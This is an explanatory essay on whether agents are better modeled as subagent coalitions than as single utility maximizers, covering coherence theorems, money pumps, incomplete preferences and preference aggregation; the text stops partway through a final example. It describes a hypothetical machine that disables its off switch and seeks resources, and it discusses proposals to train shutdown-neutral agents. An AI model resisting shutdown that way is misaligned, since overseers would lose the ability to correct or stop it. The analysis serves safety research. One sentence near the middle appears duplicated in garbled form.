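# Are agents better modeled as coalitions of subagents than as single utility maximizers?

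## What does it mean to model an agent as one utility maximizer or as several subagents?

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses among options in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The standard model gives an agent one utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. A rival model divides the agent into subagents, parts that can be described as having goals and often beliefs of their own, and explains the agent's behavior by how these parts vote, trade or bargain. A coalition is a set of subagents whose interactions produce the behavior of the whole agent.

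A woman has two job offers. The city job pays $90,000 a year and leaves her 10 days a year with her parents. The hometown job pays $60,000 and leaves her 100 days. On the single-utility model, she has an exchange rate between money and time. If $1,000 is worth one point to her and a day with her parents is worth half a point, the city job scores 90 + 5 = 95 and the hometown job scores 60 + 50 = 110, so she takes the hometown job. If a day is worth only a fifth of a point, the scores are 92 and 80, so she takes the city job. Whatever the rate, her choice doesn't depend on which job she holds now.

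On the subagent model, one part of her cares only about salary and another only about her parents, and she changes jobs only if neither part is worse off. The salary part blocks a move home from the city, and the family part blocks a move from home to the city, so she stays in whichever job she already has. She has no exchange rate between salary and being near her parents.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

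Roughly, an agent prefers one option to another if it is disposed to choose the first when both are available. Utility represents preferences as numbers. Expected utility extends this to options with uncertain results by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. Suppose the woman (at half a point per day) gets a third offer, from a start-up. She gives it a 60 percent chance of becoming a job worth 130 points and a 40 percent chance of becoming one worth 70. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 130 + 0.4 × 70 = 106, which puts it above the city job and below the hometown one. An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always chooses an option with the highest expected utility, given its own utilities and probabilities.

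It isn't obvious that anyone ought to weigh options this way. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what it takes for the description to fit. They considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and four conditions on those preferences:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
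- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y in the agent's eyes, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble on X or some third lottery Z to a gamble on Y or Z at the same odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse than Y.

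The theorem is that an agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To derive the utilities from the preferences, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for sure and taking a gamble with chance *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling every utility or adding ten to each doesn't change any of the agent's choices.

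The two models of the job-seeker differ on completeness, the condition that she either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Having to choose between two offers doesn't guarantee completeness, because she can lack a preference without being indifferent. Suppose she is a single utility maximizer and a day with her parents is worth exactly a third of a point to her. Both jobs then score 93⅓, and she is indifferent, so adding one dollar to the city salary would make her prefer the city job. If she instead has two subagents, the family part would still object to the city job after a raise of one dollar, or even a thousand. She has a preferential gap, a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to one option. Completeness forbids such gaps, so an agent with even one cannot be an expected-utility maximizer in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

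*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* defines preferences by behavior alone, so that an agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. An experimenter can then test for a gap in the agent's preferences by making one option slightly better and checking whether the agent still chooses at random.

### What circular preferences cost

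The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should obey the axioms. To argue that it should, writers on the subject use money pumps, which are series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. The standard example is an argument against circular preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, illustrates it with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

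A customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays one cent to swap it for pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and he accepts each time. He now has the slice he began with and one cent less. If the seller charges a cent for every swap, going around the cycle a hundred times costs him $3. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to score onion higher than itself. The customer could have kept his mushroom slice and his money, so he has followed a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than an available alternative in some way he cares about and better in none.

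Yudkowsky builds another money pump against violations of Independence, using a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires u($1M) > 0.9 u($5M). The second requires 0.45 u($5M) > 0.5 u($1M), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first.

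Someone could exploit such a person by giving her a switch set to the $1 million option and telling her that a coin toss will decide whether the game happens at all. Before the toss she faces the halved odds, so she pays a cent to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands in her favor, she faces the original odds and pays another cent to move the switch back.

### The case that capable agents converge on a single utility function

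According to one coherence argument, agents that are not expected-utility maximizers pursue dominated strategies. Capable agents will not do that, so they will be expected-utility maximizers. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued along these lines in 2007 and tried to derive expected utility from the absence of exploitable weaknesses. In his example, a traveler who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose spends a lot of time taking taxis around the same three cities.

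Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. In a summary that the AI researcher Richard Ngo quotes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), he expects strong optimization to remove any violation that a human could foresee. People watching a very capable machine would then be unable to predict any lapse, so they might as well model it as coherent. Yudkowsky also says that his examples are not proofs, and points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem provides such an argument.

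MIRI and others cared about this because a maximizer would usually have reason to resist being switched off and to acquire resources. Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if a certain factory gets built and 0 if not. It expects to succeed with probability 0.8 if its off switch works, since its operators may stop it, and 0.95 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch therefore has the higher expected utility, unless the utility function gives weight to the operators' control. The same reasoning applies to most goals about the state of the world, because the machine is more likely to achieve them if it keeps running, and more likely still if it has more money and computing power. So if more capable machines are more coherent, and coherent machines behave this way, then capable machines are dangerous almost regardless of what anyone wanted them to do.

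### Does coherence imply having goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the second step. His *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows that any agent can be described as maximizing some utility function. An agent's policy is the rule that fixes its action *a* after every possible history *h*. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise. The agent earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the agent maximizes U. A robot that twitches on the floor is an expected-utility maximizer under this U, and it has no use for money or for keeping its off switch out of reach. So the fact that an agent can be described as a maximizer does not, on its own, imply that it pursues goals in the sense that worries people.

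Ngo points out that the money-pump argument depends on what the utility function ranges over. Omohundro's traveler pays $50 for each leg and ends up back in San Francisco, $150 poorer. If outcomes are momentary states of the world, the money looks wasted. If outcomes are entire histories, perhaps the traveler wanted a round trip. Restricting outcomes to states would exclude goals that people really have, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because no snapshot of the world need show whether that happened. The traveler also never returns to quite the same state, having aged along the way. Ngo later lost confidence in his two formal definitions but stood by the broad point, which seems right, since the pizza customer is foolish only if we assume he cares about pizza and pennies and not about the sequence of swaps.

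That assumption is usually a good one, though, and other considerations can support it. Reinforcement learning trains a system based on its results, which tends to eliminate strategies that cycle without making progress. Shah himself, in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, thought a superintelligent system would quite likely be goal-directed by default because of economic efficiency. But he objected that this is a forecast about what people will build, which they could decide to change, and that the mathematics of coherence had made it seem more certain than it is.

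Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that Shah's argument proves less than readers took from it. She says that coherence may make some behavior much more probable without making any behavior impossible. She also says that an agent isn't coherent just because an outsider can find *some* utility function that fits its behavior, since coherence is a relation between what the agent does and what it actually prefers.

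Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what used to cost $5. Some utility function would make these choices consistent. But if the program actually prefers gym access, better access and more money, and weighs them inconsistently, then both it and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency, and competitors that waste less have an edge over it. Grace expects such fixes to leave the agent's preferences close to what they were. A creature that trades a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than come to value some elaborate sequence of trades. A less wasteful version of the same creature pushes harder toward the same things, and so is more goal-directed.

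This seems to me^ the better account of how coherence could matter, but it buys its conclusion with extra premises.

This account explains better than the theorem alone how coherence could matter, but it needs more premises. The agent must have something like preferences apart from its behavior, and it or its makers must be able to notice a conflict and fix it. Grace states these premises and doesn't claim to know how strong the force is. Humans still choose inconsistently among Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, and researchers have only begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are.

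### Utility without complete worlds

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, accepts expected utility but argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent has a computable function that assigns a utility to each complete physical configuration of the universe. An agent that cares about beauty would then need a function that can identify beauty from a description of quarks. Requiring the function to be computable also rules out some preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. Each possible world can be written as an infinite string with one digit per day, 1 if the agent presses the button that day and 0 otherwise. A program can read the string until it finds a 1 and then return 10, but if there is no 1, it reads forever and never returns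 −10.

Demski prefers a framework from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns values to events, such as "I press the button this week". These events leave the rest of the universe unspecified. If E and F cannot both happen, the value of "E or F" must be the average of their values weighted by probability, so V(E or F) = [P(E)V(E) + P(F)V(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)].

The agent can now see that it should press the button at once, without reading an infinite string to the end. Suppose it starts with probability ½ of never pressing, ¼ of pressing on day one, ⅛ of pressing on day two, and so on, so its expectation is 0. After one day without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to ⅔ and the expectation falls to about −3.3. After two days, they are ⅘ and −6.

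A critical review published with Demski's post agrees that agents need to value high-level things, but considers the proposal incomplete because it doesn't specify the language of the events or how observations change the events' values. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions. Whether or not these criticisms are right, the proposal still describes one agent with one set of valuations. Demski, Shah and Grace disagree about what a utility function is defined over and what follows from having one, but none of their arguments requires dividing the agent into subagents.

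### Behavior and architecture

Yudkowsky limits what an outsider can infer from a utility function that fits an agent's choices. He imagines a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible with $100 million. If the administrator succeeds, his spending will look as though he had put a price on a life. For example, he might accept every option under $500,000 per life saved and reject every option over $600,000. He may never have thought of a price, and may find the idea repugnant. If no option fell between those two figures, a price of $510,000 fits his choices as well as a price of $590,000.

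Much formal work also describes agents from the outside. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) is about how far a system can be seen as optimizing a goal. The paper relates its approach to work inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent.

Grace gives an example in which an agent's internal structure matters. Two couples are sitting in cars parked in their driveways. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and each blocks the other's plan. Neither car moves, so a utility function that favors staying put fits both. But the second car contains two agents in conflict, and they will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

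A system can also behave like several subagents without containing any. A short program could store two scores for every option and accept a trade only when neither score falls. It would make the same choices as the job-seeker with two subagents, including the gap in its preferences, though it contains only the scores and a rule for comparing them. A company consists of people with their own goals and beliefs, but if its owner makes every decision, a single utility function may describe its choices well.

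## Must an agent that cannot be exploited have a single utility function?

An agent with circular preferences can make a series of trades that lose it money and gain it nothing, but an agent with a preferential gap can refuse to trade. In 2019 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that nobody can exploit an agent in this way if its preferences have gaps but no cycles. He also argued that a committee is a better model of such an agent than a single utility function.

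### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth's example has four pizzas. We can describe each by two utilities, the first for a committee member who cares only about pepperoni and the second for a member who cares only about mushrooms. Cheese is (0,0), pepperoni is (1,0), mushroom is (0,1), and a pizza with both toppings is (1,1). The committee accepts a swap only if neither member's utility falls. It will trade cheese for any other pizza, but it won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. No series of swaps can leave the committee worse off, because no member's utility ever falls. The committee also wouldn't swap mushroom for a slightly larger pepperoni pizza, so it isn't indifferent between mushroom and pepperoni. Because of this preferential gap, no single utility function fits its choices.

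The construction works for any finite set of options. Draw an arrow from each option to every option the agent prefers to it. If the arrows form no loops, we can list the options so that every arrow points forward, and an option's place in the list can serve as its utility. The four pizzas allow two such lists:

- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both
- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both

Either list alone would add a preference between pepperoni and mushroom that the agent doesn't have. A committee with one member for each list accepts a swap only if both lists rank the new option higher, which matches the agent's actual preferences. The smallest number of members that can reproduce an agent's preferences this way is called the order dimension of those preferences. It is one for an agent that ranks everything and two in the pizza example. With *n* options it can be as high as *n*/2, so an agent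 with arbitrary preferences over complete states of the world might need more committee members than the agent has atoms. Human preferences are not arbitrary, though, and probably need far fewer.

Wentworth used the same idea to explain path dependence. Suppose a traveler prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent until we split "New York" into two states, one for each route. The traveler can't move between these two states and has no preference between them.

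In a market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth. Suppose peppers and mushrooms cost $1 each, and Alice always keeps two-thirds of her wealth in peppers and Bob one-third, with the rest in mushrooms. If Alice has $90 and Bob has $30, together they hold 70 peppers and 50 mushrooms. If Bob has the $90 and Alice the $30, they hold 50 peppers and 70 mushrooms. Prices and total wealth are the same in both cases, so a single buyer with a fixed utility function would choose the same basket each time, unless it valued the two baskets equally. The market's holdings depend on who profited from earlier trades, which the prices don't show.

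One reader objected that subagent theories of the mind are supposed to involve more than incomplete preferences without cycles. Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is already a severe restriction. He also conjectured that evolution would rarely produce committee-like behavior without real subagents. He argued that rearranging subagents keeps the preferences free of cycles, while a random change to some other design probably would not.

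But this depends on each member having a veto. If three members rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB and decide by majority, the group will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wentworth agreed with another reader that his argument depends mostly on the unanimity rule. So the argument gives a way to describe a system's choices, but its account of what is inside the system is only a conjecture.

### Adding uncertainty

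Wentworth considered only choices whose results are certain. He conjectured that, under uncertainty, an unexploitable agent would behave like a committee of expected-utility maximizers. He called the problem wide open, but economists had already solved a good part of it.

In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped Completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and kept the others. He showed that some utility function *u* still fits the agent's preferences in one direction. As *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) puts it in symbols, if the agent prefers X to Y, then u(X) > u(Y), but the reverse need not hold. Aumann's function is therefore like one of Wentworth's lists. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that a whole set *U* of utility functions can capture such preferences exactly:

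X is at least as good as Y if and only if E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every *u* in *U*.

The set is also essentially unique, according to *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022). Each member of the pizza committee values a 60 percent chance of both toppings and a 40 percent chance of cheese at 0.6, and a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom at 0.5, so the committee prefers the first gamble. It won't exchange a certain pepperoni pizza for either gamble, because the pepperoni member would be worse off.

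Members can also disagree about probabilities. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) credits Truman Bewley with the rule that an agent with several probability estimates prefers one option to another only if it is better under every estimate. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a horse wins and costs $100 if it loses, and the agent's two estimates of the horse's chances are 70 and 40 percent. The bet is worth $40 on the first estimate and −$20 on the second, so the agent declines both this bet and the opposite one.

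*Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) points out that gaps in an agent's preferences can come from incomplete beliefs, incomplete tastes or both. In 2013 Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni represented such preferences by a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a utility function. This representation is very close to the committee Wentworth had in mind.

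But these economists start from axioms such as Independence, whereas Wentworth wanted to derive the committee from the fact that nobody can exploit the agent. The theorems also leave open what an agent does when its members disagree. In 2005, Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Ok studied one answer, that the agent keeps what it has, as the veto committee does.

### Why the members might sign a contract

Nate Soares, who led MIRI, disputed Wentworth's conclusion in conversation with him. Soares argued that a veto committee avoids losses but passes up certain gains, and that smart agents who value resources would find a way to take those gains.

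Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will get one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each vetoes any offer that would lose them $1, they will turn down whichever one they get. If they agree beforehand to accept either one, each can expect to gain about $500,000, even if they can't pay each other afterward.

Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, because the subagents could do better by signing a contract. In their example, John and David share a pizza, get a few random offers to swap it for another, and accept only if both prefer the new one.

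| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they could move 0.1 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, David's expected utility would rise by 0.1 × (2 − 1) = 0.1 and John's by 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1.

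They can do this by giving up some of their vetoes at random. Suppose they are equally likely to hold mushroom or anchovy, and will get one offer, which is anchovy with probability 0.2, pepperoni with probability 0.4 and cheese otherwise. John gives up his veto on anchovy. This moves 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of probability from mushroom to anchovy. David flips a coin before the offer arrives and gives up his veto on pepperoni if it lands heads. This moves 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 from anchovy to pepperoni. The chance of ending up with anchovy is unchanged, and 0.1 of probability has moved from mushroom to pepperoni.

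Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any case in which the committee prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. As long as such a trio of options remains, some contract would benefit every member. When none remains, the options fall into groups of equals that can be ranked, so a single utility function can represent the committee's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences that a utility function can represent are stable.

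The argument has several weak points, most of which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. John and David must agree on how likely the offers are, or there may be no contract that both like. They must also be short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process could supply the foresight.

The trades also have to be possible. A reader of *Why Not Subagents?* imagined a contract under which John would die so that David could live, and David would later die so that John could live in freedom. This contract can't work because death is irreversible. Wentworth accepted that if a needed trade has zero probability, the members may have no reason to complete their preferences. Another reader pointed out that arranging contracts takes resources, and that people with private information sometimes fail to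 make deals that would benefit them both.

### The missing argument for Completeness

Earlier in 2023, Thornley had reviewed the theorems that writers on AI cite in support of the coherence argument. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey all derive a utility function from axioms about preferences, and none of them concerns dominated strategies. Richard Cox's theorem is about degrees of belief, as are the "Dutch book" arguments, which show how a bookmaker can profit from someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

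Completeness therefore needs its own argument. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers money pumps for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but he assumes Completeness when arguing for the other three. His money pump for Completeness uses three options: A is a Fabergé egg and a dollar, A− is the egg alone, and B is a long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of the others. It might therefore swap A for B and then B for A−, which leaves it a dollar worse off.

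The agent does not have to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that the agent considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that gives up A for the album will then keep the album. He argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent gave up A and must now choose between B and C. The policy would conflict with its preferences only if it preferred A to B and B to C, because the policy would then stop it from choosing B. But in that case it would prefer A to both, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices.

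Yudkowsky replied that he could supply the missing axiom. He argued that an agent with no preference between two goods should not object to swapping them, so he would swap them in whichever direction completed a money pump. Thornley answered that an agent with his policy would object. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and compared Thornley's case to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. A rock is a poor comparison, since we can describe it as indifferent between all options. An agent can want things and still avoid the pump if it pays for a better egg, sometimes swaps that egg for the album, and then refuses to trade the album for a worse egg.

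### Does the agent complete its preferences anyway?

Under Thornley's policy, an agent considers only its past choices, so it can still pass up gains. In reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley proposed the Caprice Rule, under which the agent also considers future trades. The agent rules out a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good according to all of the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

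Suppose John and David hold mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. The Caprice Rule forbids keeping the mushroom, because both would be better off ending with pepperoni. They may stop at anchovy or continue to pepperoni. The rule therefore already shifts the probability that the contract was supposed to shift, without giving them a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

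Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley extended the rule to cover this. If the pair has a 50 percent chance of being offered pepperoni, and would accept it with probability *p*, then taking anchovy now is a lottery with a 0.5*p* chance of pepperoni. They can compare that lottery with mushroom, and whichever they choose, they don't knowingly pick something worse. An agent that has no idea the offer might come could end up worse off, but it wouldn't notice the loss and so would have no reason to change its preferences.

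The remaining case is a far-sighted designer who builds a short-sighted agent. Thornley grants that the designer may then want to complete the agent's preferences, but not always. Suppose two money pumps are equally likely, one penalizing the agent for choosing A and the other for choosing B. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of following a dominated strategy is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever *p* is. Giving the agent a fixed preference between A and B would therefore not reduce that chance.

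Another reader suspected that the Caprice Rule slowly completes the agent's preferences, since each arbitrary choice rules out some later ones. Thornley agreed that this could happen, but only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen. He also conceded that an agent with gaps in its preferences might not mind filling them, and that he had not solved this problem.

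Sami Petersen gave a more formal answer in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, resembles the Caprice Rule. The agent may choose any available plan that it does not consider worse than another available plan or an earlier alternative. Petersen proved that such an agent never knowingly accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. So an agent can avoid exploitation without a single utility function, provided that it can plan.

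Petersen also considered whether the gaps would disappear over time. He imagines a mule that cannot compare hay with water and sets off toward the hay. We can now predict where it will end up, but it was free to go the other way and may do so next time. Unexpected options are harder to handle, because they can make the agent's earlier choices restrict its later ones. Petersen proved a limit on this effect for cases without chance events. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank options within each group but not across groups, at least one option from each group stays open to free choice, however many decisions the agent faces.

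Wentworth objected that an agent that picks a plan at random and then sticks to it will act from then on as if its preferences were complete, and that someone who wants to control an AI system cares about what it does after it has picked. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't reveal a lasting preference, since the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. Petersen's theorem is a reply to the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must lose out, but it doesn't show that training would produce such agents. One critic also says that anyone able to build such an agent could just as easily build a similar one with complete preferences.

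### Using gaps to keep AI agents neutral about shutdown

Thornley wants to build AI agents with gaps in their preferences. An agent that is merely indifferent between a short life and a long one will start to resist shutdown as soon as the long life gets slightly better. So he proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length. Such an agent might prefer earning $10 to earning $5 before a given shutdown time, but no amount of money would make it prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one. He proves that, given some further conditions, the agent would maximize expected utility as if it were certain that it could not affect when it was shut down. It can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it.

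*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also links safe shutdown to incomplete preferences. In its model, every action comes with a decision about whether to shut down, and the agent's preferences about shutdown must be independent of its preferences about everything else.

Researchers train Thornley's agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and preventing them from remembering earlier choices. The best strategy is then to choose a length at random. Carissa Cullen and colleagues used this method in 2026 on agents that collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose almost evenly at random between lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible at each length.

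Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that such agents have a high "safety tax", meaning they give up too much performance for safety. In one grid world, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness misses this difference because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result in a game of the same length, a limitation they acknowledge.

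Some of this drawback is unavoidable, because Thornley wants to prevent an agent from prolonging its life whenever doing so earns more coins. Thorstad doubts that this precaution is necessary. If people urgently ask an AI system to shut down, the request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and a system that cares about human wishes would have reason to comply. He argues that people who expect the system to resist anyway have not yet defended the assumptions this requires about its beliefs and its concern for people.

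## When several utility maximizers combine, is the result a utility maximizer?

Wentworth and Lorell argued that the members of a veto committee would sign contracts until a single utility function described their joint choices. The economist John Harsanyi had reached a related result in 1955 from different assumptions. Suppose that a group and each of its members meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Suppose also that the group prefers X to Y if every member does, and is indifferent between them if every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members'.

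### Adding utilities

The proof is easiest to see with two members. The group is indifferent whenever both members are, so its utility for a lottery can depend only on the two members' expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility for the toss is halfway between its expected utilities for the two lotteries, and the same must be true of the group. Only a weighted sum, plus possibly a constant that doesn't affect any choice, always behaves this way. The result also holds approximately when the group departs slightly from unanimity. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proved that if a group violates the unanimity conditions by no more than some amount, its utility function differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount.

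Harsanyi assumed that the group is an expected-utility maximizer and worked out which utility functions it could have. He didn't show that agents who merge would want to create such a maximizer. His theorem also doesn't determine the weights in the group's weighted sum of utilities. Doubling all of Alice's utilities changes none of her preferences, but it doubles her influence on the sum unless the group halves her weight. The members therefore have to choose the weights by other means, such as bargaining.

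Ngo considers the weighted sum too inflexible. In his example, Alice and Bob share a cake, and each values cake linearly. If Alice gets a fraction *x*, her utility is *x* and Bob's is 1 − *x*. With weight *w* for Alice and 1 − *w* for Bob, the merged agent's utility is

*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)*x*.

If *w* is more than ½, this rises with *x*, so Alice gets the whole cake. If *w* is less than ½, Bob gets it. If *w* is ½, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions of the cake, and a tiny bribe could persuade it to give Bob everything.

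The problem comes partly from the linear utilities. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, an even split scores 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with equal weights, while giving everything to one person scores only 1. Someone who does value cake linearly would trade one cake for a 50 percent chance of slightly more than two. If two such people are equally likely to be the cheaper one to supply, they might agree that the cake should always go to whoever is cheaper. So the example doesn't show that maximizers would refuse to merge this way, but the merged agent will treat them equally only when that produces the highest total.

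### Members with different beliefs

Harsanyi assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities for each lottery. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two players, such as two countries or a couple, who disagree about what will happen but build a machine to act for them both. They want the machine's policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would benefit one player without harming the other. Each player judges the policy by their own beliefs.

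Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

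A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If Alice's share of the weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever color it sees. If her share is outside that range, the robot gives the whole cake to the same person regardless of the color.

Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must use each player's own beliefs to judge what is good for that player. After each observation, it must also multiply each player's weight by the probability that the player gave to that observation. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each, and something happens that Alice gave a probability of 0.8 and Bob 0.2. The weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, a ratio of 4 to 1. A second such event would make it 16 to 1. In the cake example, seeing red makes the ratio 9 to 1, so Alice gets the whole cake.

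The weights shift because both players prefer that at the start. A Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's expected utility and Bob's. Alice thinks red is more likely, so her expected utility depends mostly on what the machine does if it sees red. Bob thinks green is more likely, so his depends mostly on what it does if it sees green. Both therefore expect to gain from a bet in which the winner gets more influence over the machine. If they had the same beliefs, the weights would never change, and the machine would maximize Harsanyi's sum.

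This machine is a strange kind of utility maximizer. Its policy is optimal for a single agent that is unsure whether it is in a world where Alice's beliefs are correct and her utility function is the right one to maximize, or a world where the same is true of Bob's. Such an agent treats the color of a cake as evidence about whose wishes matter, which neither Alice nor Bob would do. Critch suggests that if a person's mind combined several outlooks in this way, shifts in their weights might feel like discovering answers to moral questions.

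The theorem assumes the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something Alice hasn't, she should learn from him before betting against him. Pareto optimality is also a weak requirement, since a machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob can meet it. The players still have to bargain over the initial weights, and either might gain by lying about their beliefs or about how well they would do without a deal.

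### Multiplying utilities

Scott Garrabrant (2022) uses "geometric rationality" for methods that tend to maximize a geometric average, or equivalently an average logarithm. One of them, Nash bargaining, picks the option with the highest product of the members' gains over what each would get without a deal. If Alice and Bob would get no cake without a deal, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is Alice's share. This is 0 if either gets everything and reaches its maximum of ¼ when they split the cake evenly. Doubling Alice's utilities doubles every product, which doesn't change which option wins, so the two don't need a common scale. They do need to agree on what happens if there is no deal.

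Now suppose they can't cut the cake. Giving it to either person makes the product of their utilities 0, but a coin toss gives each an expected utility of ½, for a product of ¼. So the pair prefers the toss to either of its possible results. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference, because its utility for the toss is the average of its utilities for the two results.

The pair's preferences violate Independence. The pair prefers the toss to giving Alice the cake, and Independence requires this preference to stay the same if we mix each option half-and-half with giving Bob the cake. But the toss then becomes a one-quarter chance for Alice and a three-quarters chance for Bob, with a product of 3/16. Giving Alice the cake becomes a fair coin toss, with a product of ¼, so the pair now prefers that option.

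Garrabrant defends such choices with the example of a couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80 percent chance of getting a job offer in California. He would love to live there, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. The following utilities are made up, but they fit the story.

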